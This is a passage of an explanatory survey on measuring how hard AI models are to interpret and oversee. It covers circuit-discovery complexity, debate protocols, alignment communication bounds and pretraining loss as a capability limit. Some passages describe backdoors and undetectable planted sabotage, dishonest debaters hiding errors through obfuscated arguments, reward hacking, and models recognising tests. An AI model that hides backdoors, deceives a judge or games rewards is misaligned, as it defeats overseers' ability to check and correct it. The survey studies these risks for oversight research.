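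These questions are about a model's inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about its neurons, or units, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean a group of neurons that together produce some behavior, unlike the diagrams of gates described earlier.

Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's answer on one input is NP-complete, and finding one that reproduces its answers on all inputs is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Making the network shallower would not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation, such as a fast method that always finds a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

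Less ambitious questions can be much easier to answer. Algorithms can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another. They can also quickly find a circuit that reproduces the network's answer on one input and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. One way is to remove neurons from the whole network one at a time until the answer changes. The neurons present just before the change form such a circuit, though it may include many that aren't needed.

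Another useful question is whether a behavior would persist no matter which neurons in a chosen group were removed. The computation needed to answer it can grow exponentially with the size of the group, but not with the size of the network. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, few enough for a computer to test them all.

### Why hard problems may be easy in practice

A hardness result means that no fast method works for every network, if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold. To prove one, theorists usually construct networks whose weights encode a difficult logic puzzle, and ordinary training may never produce such networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge their focus on the worst case as a limitation. The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are an easier case, because their structure made it possible to prove 95.3% accuracy with about four million times less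 computation than running every input.

Even NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice. Engineers routinely solve large logic puzzles with programs called SAT solvers, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that many of the questions about a single input can be translated into such puzzles. The questions about all inputs generally can't be, unless the translation is enormous.

Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make the search easier, though they accept that one could exist. Current methods for finding circuits often give different results depending on the task and settings, and the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proved that, for neural networks, restricting the questions to realistic inputs leaves them in the same complexity classes, so the restriction doesn't help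 in general. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is one attempt to combine automated searches with guarantees.

The worst case is also more relevant if someone has hidden something in a network, because they can choose a hard case. But a hardness class describes how the computation needed to explain a network grows over a whole family of networks, so it can't serve as a score for a particular model. Two models from the same family belong to the same class even if one takes a thousand times longer to explain.

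### A theorem about complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that applies however much computing time is available. They show that these four conditions can't all hold:

- The AI's environment is complex, meaning that no short program can produce the right outputs from the inputs.
- The AI performs well, meaning that it gives the right outputs a high probability.
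- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed procedure can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone wants.
- The explanation is short enough for a person to understand.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Suppose that we have a completely faithful explanation of how an AI responds to a prompt *x*. It gives us the probability Q(*y* | *x*) of every answer *y*, so we can design a code that specifies the right answer in about log₂(1/Q(*y* | *x*)) bits. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that prints *y* when given *x*. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one that does so, whose length is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(*y* | *x*). Therefore

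log₂(1/Q(*y* | *x*)) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ K(*y* | *x*) + *c*

where ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits and *c* is a constant, possibly negative, that doesn't depend on the AI, the prompt or the answer. If the answer is complex and the AI gives it a high probability, ℓ has to be large.

Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 3,000 bits and the AI gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If we ignore *c*, the explanation needs at least 1,978 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 280 characters, short enough for anyone to read.

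The inequality never requires the explanation for one prompt to be much longer than the answer. A program can contain the answer itself, so K(*y* | *x*) is at most slightly more than the answer's length. We can get a stronger limit for the whole model by treating a large batch of prompts and answers as a single input and output. The strength of that limit depends on the complexity of the batch, which nobody can calculate.

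This reliance on an uncomputable quantity is a serious practical problem. Chaitin's limit on proofs also means nobody can prove that a particular set of answers is complex enough for the theorem to matter. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing their measure of the environment in practice. They argue that tasks such as writing text are probably complex, since no program did them well before large language models. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how complex the tasks are.

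The constant *c* depends on the fixed procedure for interpreting explanations, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language. If that procedure contained a copy of the model's weights, *c* would be so negative that the inequality would be uninformative. Similarly, an explanation long enough for a specialist may be far too short for someone without the specialist's background knowledge.

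Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete. This seems reasonable for large models, but oversight doesn't always need complete explanations. An overseer who wants to know whether a model would delete a company's backups doesn't need the exact probability of every sentence the model might write. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on partial ones to future work.

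### When a short explanation is wrong or unreadable

A short explanation can be wrong if researchers test it on too few inputs. A popular automated method removes parts of a network one at a time, as long as the behavior hardly changes on the test examples. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this can explain why the resulting circuits often fail on other inputs, since matching the network on all inputs is a much harder problem. Preferring the smallest circuit that passes the tests can make this worse, because parts that matter only for rare inputs, such as those that implement a backdoor, are the easiest to remove.

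Experiments on the network can also make a wrong explanation look right. Supporters of the earlier explanation that Wu and colleagues examined had tested it by altering parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that they knew didn't fit the explanation, and the results still seemed to support it.

An explanation can also be short, accurate and unreadable. "Feature 4,017 at strength 3" takes very few bits but means nothing until someone works out what feature 4,017 responds to. If that took ten minutes per feature, labelling GPT-2's 25,000 features would take more than 4,000 hours. It would take far longer if people had to understand the features in combination, because there are about 312 million pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that people be able to understand each feature separately, but the bit count doesn't measure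 this.

The length of a compact proof is also an incomplete measure of how hard a model is to explain. No person would read through 34 million arithmetic operations, and the length leaves out the general argument that gives them meaning. It also leaves out the time researchers spent working out how the network operates, which is probably most of the interpretability burden. Two networks could have equally short proofs even if one took an afternoon to understand and the other took a year.

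## Measuring the cost of checking a model's work

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, as with prime factors. If a model claims that some of 60 invoices add up to exactly £1,000,000, checking the combination it proposes takes at most 59 additions, while finding one by trying every combination could take about a billion billion attempts. The work needed to check a model's answers may therefore be a better guide to how hard it is to oversee than the work needed to explain its network.

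The opposite claim, that no combination adds up to £1,000,000, is much harder to check, because no one knows of a type of short proof that works in every case. Many claims that matter to an overseer have this form, such as the claim that a program has no security flaws.

### Checking by asking questions

Asking questions can make some of these claims checkable. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind person, but a friend says their colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who saw no difference would have to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

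In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even if it takes exponentially long. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

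Shamir's method needs an exact description of the calculation. But oversight often depends on human judgement, such as whether a contract clause is fair, which nobody can write out as code. Theorists model human judgement as a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false for calculations that query a black box.

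### A debate over a million steps

A second model can solve this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two models argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. In one of the paper's examples, one model recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument out of the enormous number the models could have pursued.

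Longer debates let the same judge decide harder questions. If one model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the judge can decide problems in NP. If a second model can reply once, the judge can decide problems in Σ₂ᵖ, which include finding the smallest reason for a neural network's decision. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE if both models play optimally and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question.

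Suppose a model, the proposer, starts with an empty account, applies a million transactions in order, and reports a final balance of £52,310. A second model, the challenger, reports that the balance should be £52,210. The proposer must then give the balance halfway through, and the challenger marks it as right or wrong. They repeat this for the half that contains the error.

| Round | Proposer states the balance after transaction | Challenger's reply | Transactions still in dispute |
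|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Right | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Wrong | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Wrong | 500,001 to 625,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | Right | 562,501 to 625,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 at the latest | | | 613,482 only |

Transaction 613,482 was a deposit of £40, but the proposer's balance rose by £140. The judge followed about 20 short exchanges and checked one addition. For a billion transactions, the judge would follow only about 30 exchanges.

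False midpoint balances don't help the proposer. If the opening balance is correct and the final balance is wrong, at least one half must start with a correct balance and end with a wrong one. The challenger picks such a half each time until only one transaction remains. If all the proposer's balances are correct, the challenger ends up disputing a correct addition and loses.

The method assumes the challenger can work out the true balances, which may mean repeating the whole calculation. It also works only for deterministic calculations, because two honest runs of a random process can give different results. More generally, debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting.

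"AI Safety via Debate" reports a simple experiment in which a classifier identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debating programs chose which pixels to reveal.

### Debaters with limited time

A problem in PSPACE may require an exponentially long calculation. The judge could check a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps in only about 100 exchanges, but no real model could carry it out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore limit debate to calculations that the debaters can finish in a reasonable time, and call this version doubly-efficient debate.

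In the simplest version of the debate, the proposer writes out every step, the challenger names one that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the calculation is. To check a long contract, for example, a human rater would read a fixed number of sentences. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of each model that can't communicate, which makes it harder for a model to keep false answers consistent.

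Another version allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose the proposer, a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, excludes one study as flawed. It has to state the probability that a rater would agree, say 75%. If the challenger objects, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

A fixed number of judgements can still be large. In this version the number depends on K, a limit on how much the final answer can shift when the raters' probabilities shift slightly. With the published protocol's constants and K = 1, settling one objection would take about 20 million judgements. Proofs like this rarely use the smallest constants that would work, so a practical version might need far fewer, but any estimate of the number should include the constants.

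The main restriction on doubly-efficient debate is that the proposer must be able to write out a complete argument that people could, in principle, check from start to finish. If a model recognises a promising drug from patterns it can't put into words, this method can't be used to check its choice.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Breaking a claim into parts and debating only one of them would avoid writing out the full argument, but it lets a dishonest model hide its error. Suppose a proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows both models that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would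 require factoring the number, so it has to guess, and it loses if it guesses wrong.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier experiments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) deal with it by having the challenger, now called the estimator, give a probability for each part of the argument. In the example, it could give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The proposer, now called the prover, then chooses a range and says whether that probability is too high or too low. Its reward depends on the size of the error, and it has to get the direction right. Since the prover can't find the factor either, it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it divides that range into ten again, the error falls to about 1 point.

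However, a prover with a correct argument can lose, because the estimator can give low probabilities to many true claims. An honest prover needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Even without stability, an honest estimator can defeat false claims on average.

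These guarantees can be weak in practice. If the argument divides into *d* levels, the honest prover's expected reward may be as low as 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one in four million, which would be a very faint training signal. The original definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

### A score for how fragile an argument is

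Stability can serve as a complexity measure for arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, showed that it is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that theorists already used to study how many questions a checker has to ask. To calculate it, we give each part of the argument a weight *t*ᵢ, so that the weights in any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

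ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ

Suppose a model says that most of the 99 papers on a question support its answer, and it counts 66 in favor. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be miscounted to overturn the majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the condition, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
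|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the answer | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the answer | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| A proof needs all 99 steps to be right | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

In the debate that Li and colleagues designed, the challenger can reject an argument for being too sensitive. Otherwise it picks a part at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves on to that part. The challenger doesn't have to know where the error is, so the trick with the prime number no longer works.

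Each level of the argument divides the chance of finding an error by at most ρ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so 191 runs would catch it at least 95% of the time. An argument with 99 parts at each level has 970,299 claims at the bottom, so this takes far less work than checking them all. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the sensitivity is at least 4 at each of the three levels, any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time.

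Having both upper and lower bounds is an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity and opaque serial depth, for which researchers can usually give only upper bounds. The score is also fairly hard to game, because a model can lower it by giving more evidence than the conclusion needs. However, it describes an argument, not the model that produced it. The theory also defines the judge's answers as correct, so a model could still win by relying on claims that people tend to misjudge. Li and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge stronger ones. In the Elo study described earlier, greater general capability helped the judge more than the debaters.

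Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate works only if the two models have equal abilities and at least one is truthful. They designed interactive proofs that use a single model. Other researchers had shown that such proofs can't exist for every calculation that consults a black box, but these work if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If that share is 1%, the verifier needs on the order of 100 judgements in the version that uses the fewest. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier can't rely on so few, because the model could hide a single false one anywhere.

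### How few bits a judge has to read

Checking takes far less work if the challenger can find the error itself. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

For a circuit with a million gates, the proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits, and then its output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

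The judge can't do much better. Each bit it reads can lead it to one of two places to look next, so it can reach fewer than 2^*k* places by reading *k* bits. If the answer could depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits.

This is encouraging for oversight, but it makes debate query complexity a poor way to rank tasks. With a million input bits, the judge must read between 20 and 23 bits for a calculation of a million gates, and between 20 and 43 for one of a trillion gates. Even small differences between tasks are hard to prove. A proof that some efficiently computable function of *n* bits requires reading log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, but the best such lower bound when the paper appeared was about 5*n*.

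The theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge knows the exact circuit. Twenty-three bits is about three characters of text, which is too little for anyone to judge a claim about a real program without already knowing a great deal about it. The open problems Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include debaters with limited computing power and judges whose reasoning is opaque.

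### The cost of reaching agreement

In all these debates, everyone accepts the same judge, but people and AI systems may start with different beliefs about what counts as good behavior, and resolving the differences takes communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures how much communication is needed in a model with N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks, which are objectives to agree on, such as honesty or privacy. Each task has D possible states, and a function scores each state between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, every pair's expected scores for each task differ by at most ε.

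Nayebi proved that in the worst case, any method of communicating needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M N² log(1/ε)

The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so the formula is useful for comparing two situations but doesn't give an actual number of bits.

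For a narrower class of methods, the bound also depends on the number of states:

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. The agents must first agree on starting beliefs, and each bit they exchange can change those beliefs only by a limited factor. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about a trillion. Even with ν = 0.001, the first term would be about a billion, while log₂(1/ε) is about 7 for ε = 0.01.

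Agents with limited computing power can do much worse. In one case, two agents differ mainly about a rare state and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. They need at least about 1/ν samples, which is around a million if ν is one in a million. Nayebi also gives an example in which the upper bound on the number of operations exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, but this bound is for one method, and a better method might take far fewer.

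These results rule out any method that is guaranteed to reach agreement efficiently on an enormous list of values. Efficient agreement may still be possible on a short list, or in cases with a helpful structure, because the lower bounds come from specially constructed functions and beliefs. Nayebi recommends choosing a few objectives and concentrating on the states that matter most for safety. He also concludes that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces. The mathematics alone doesn't support so strong a claim, because a rare, unsampled state gives a model an opportunity for reward hacking, which it may not take.

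Communication cost has further weaknesses as a measure of oversight difficulty. Two models with the same tasks, states and overseers get different scores only if their initial beliefs differ, and nobody can measure those beliefs across a trillion states. Agents can also agree and still be wrong. The N² in the formulas may overstate the cost because it comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, including pairs of AI systems whose agreement may not matter.

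### How much an overseer has to know

An overseer who has settled on a goal still needs enough information to keep the system within bounds. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, described a limit on control called the law of requisite variety. Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. Measured in bits, the uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty in the disturbances minus the variety of the controller's responses, assuming that no single response can turn different disturbances into the same outcome.

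Suppose a system can be in any of 4,096 equally likely states (12 bits of uncertainty), and the overseer receives a 4-bit report on it. The report can distinguish only 16 groups of states, so the overseer can choose among at most 16 responses based on it. At least 4,096/16 = 256 outcomes remain possible, which is 12 − 4 = 8 bits of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit that makes the assumption explicit:

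ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is how much a controller can reduce the system's entropy by observing the system and acting on it. ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observing it, and I(X; C) is the information the controller gains about the system's state. In the example, I(X; C) is at most 4 bits, so at least 8 bits of entropy remain if ΔH_open is zero.

ΔH_open is zero when every available action merely rearranges the states, as when a controller can only flip a switch or leave it alone. But if the overseer can shut the system down, which puts it in the same "off" state wherever it started, ΔH_open is 12 bits, and the overseer can remove all the uncertainty without any report.

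Some systems also keep producing new uncertainty. If every available action doubles the range of possible states at each step, the controller has to gain at least one bit of information per step to keep the range from growing. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes related limits on any controller that stabilises a system using only past and present information, including controllers that learn.

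Raw variety overstates what an overseer needs to know, because most differences between states don't matter. A model could phrase the same harmless answer in 4,096 ways, and the overseer would have no reason to tell them apart. If the only decision is whether to allow or block an action, one bit is enough, however many actions the model could take. Producing that bit may still take a lot of work, since a monitor might have to read thousands of lines of code to decide whether to raise an alarm. These limits therefore show how much information must reach the overseer, but not how much effort it takes to extract.

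Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant certain behaviors that are infeasible to detect. So no efficient test can certify every model, and a good score on any measure that is practical to compute can't rule out sabotage.

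## Using prediction loss as a measure of capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how powerful their models become, and base these limits on prediction loss, among other measurements. Loss is the average error a base model (one that has been pretrained but hasn't yet had any reinforcement learning) makes in predicting text it didn't see in training. Like many of the other measures, it comes from information theory, but developers already calculate it for every large model they train.

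### Predicting text and compressing it

To show how the calculation works, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its output includes a probability for "chocolate" as the next token. If that probability is 0.25, the error on this token is ln(1/0.25), or 1.39 nats, which is 2 bits. The loss is the average error over all N tokens in the test text:

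loss = (1/N) Σ ln(1/*pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to token *i*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is just another name for the loss.

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each token a share equal to its probability. The sender then keeps the actual next token's share, divides it in the same way for the token after it, and so on. If "chocolate" has a probability of 0.25 and the full stop after it has a probability of 0.5, the remaining range has a width of 1/8, and picking out a number inside it takes about 3 bits. The receiver can work out both tokens from that number by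 running the model. The compressed size of a long text is therefore almost exactly the loss times the number of tokens, converted from nats to bits.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it stores a text in *n* bits, it in effect gives that text a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so comparing the compressed lengths of different continuations gives a prediction.

In terms of minimum description length, prediction loss measures the compressed size of the data, L(data | model), but not the size of the model, L(model), even though the sender and receiver both need the model. A developer can therefore lower the loss by using a bigger model, with no penalty for its size. Epiplexity, by contrast, estimates how much structure a network has learned in reaching its final loss.

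### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Developers usually report loss per token, but their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, don't all cut it in the same places. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, or about four characters of English. That is 0.90/(0.693 × 4), or 0.325 bits per byte, so the model compresses the text to about 4% of its original size. A second model compresses the same text equally well, but its tokens average 3 bytes. Each of its tokens contains less text, so its loss per token is three quarters as large.

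| | 4 bytes per token | 3 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Perplexity | 2.46 | 1.96 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.325 |

OpenAI expects major new capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. By that standard, the second model would already be past the danger point and the first would be far short of it, even though the two predict equally well.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this objection on the day OpenAI made its proposal. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would be stricter for Anthropic. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference isn't hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy, since it takes only one division.

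It is hard to agree on a test text, because a model trained on a lot of similar text will have a lower loss on it without necessarily being better at anything else. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on different datasets by their benchmark scores instead of their loss on a fixed text, even though benchmark scores are noisier.

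Even one company's figures may not be comparable between models. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If the new tokens held 3% more text on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.937 with no change in compression. That shift is larger than the average yearly improvement at the time, so it could hide real progress.

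### Universal intelligence and benchmark scores

The idea that compression has something to do with intelligence is much older than these models. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to predict how the environment will respond, and short descriptions of what it has seen tend to give the best predictions.

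Nobody can calculate this number, because K is uncomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Loss on a fixed text is a practical substitute for part of it, measuring prediction but not actions or rewards. Weights & Biases reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team treated pretraining as compression and preferred loss to task benchmarks.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area, the average score rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed text better, with a correlation of around −0.95 between bits per character and score.

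Soon afterwards, reasoning models made pretraining loss a less complete measure of capability, because it doesn't measure any improvement that comes after pretraining. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

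### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss has since fallen below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That model would need 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to store the same code, if both used the same tokeniser. Most of the decline is recent. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress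 in between must have come from training after pretraining.

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities mainly emerge when models get better at compression. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them yet. This is probably the best argument for using loss, because loss can show that a model has become unusually strong before anyone knows which abilities have improved, whereas a benchmark can only test for an ability that someone thought of in advance.

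He also expects such models to be harder to oversee, because the main methods of auditing alignment would work less well and the models would more often recognise tests and training. He therefore proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. An industry standard would state the first limit and what developers have to achieve before going beyond it.

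*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki himself names: it is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from evaluations that anyone could act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The floor is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, and it is above zero because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. The size of a given improvement depends on where the floor is. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if the floor is 0.30.

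The average also hides which predictions improved. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, and a model raises its probability for the correct token in those cases from 1% to 99%. Its loss falls by ln(99)/1,000, or 0.0046. Another model learns a company's formatting habits and raises its probability for half of all tokens from 90% to 95%. Its loss falls by 0.027, nearly six times as much. A small fall in loss could therefore reflect a large gain in reasoning or a slight gain in something trivial. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related point that equal steps in loss needn't be equal steps in ability, and that benchmark indexes have the same defect.

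### The change of pace in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break point, leaving out one unreleased internal model. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

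Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the one before, so a curve that gets steeper needs an explanation. One possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but treats it as the default and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

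Another possibility is that AI is speeding up the research, though the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, not OpenAI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. However, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Even a doubling would not explain a sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss.

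Better training data may also have contributed. In experiments with small models, Patel and Han found that improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 made pretraining 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models and training methods. If OpenAI's newer datasets contain more or better code, that would lower the loss on a test made of code.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of this kind. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. In open models, losses on code, web text and other material rise and fall together, which is some evidence against the objection.

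If the catching-up explanation is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas AI-driven research could keep it going or speed it up. Data from a few more models should help distinguish the two explanations. Plotting loss against training compute, as Raschka suggests, would also help by showing how much of the drop came from larger training runs.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

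Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

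| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is the more capable model. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do but not the most.

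According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, scores on Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with those on the public index, because Anthropic's relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The public index still supports Kaplan's point, since o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap.

The same table contains some support for Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss may still rank capability fairly well among models with similar later training. In the table, it misranks models only when a reasoning model is compared with an ordinary chat model, or when two reasoning models had different amounts of reinforcement learning.

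### Progress at a fixed loss

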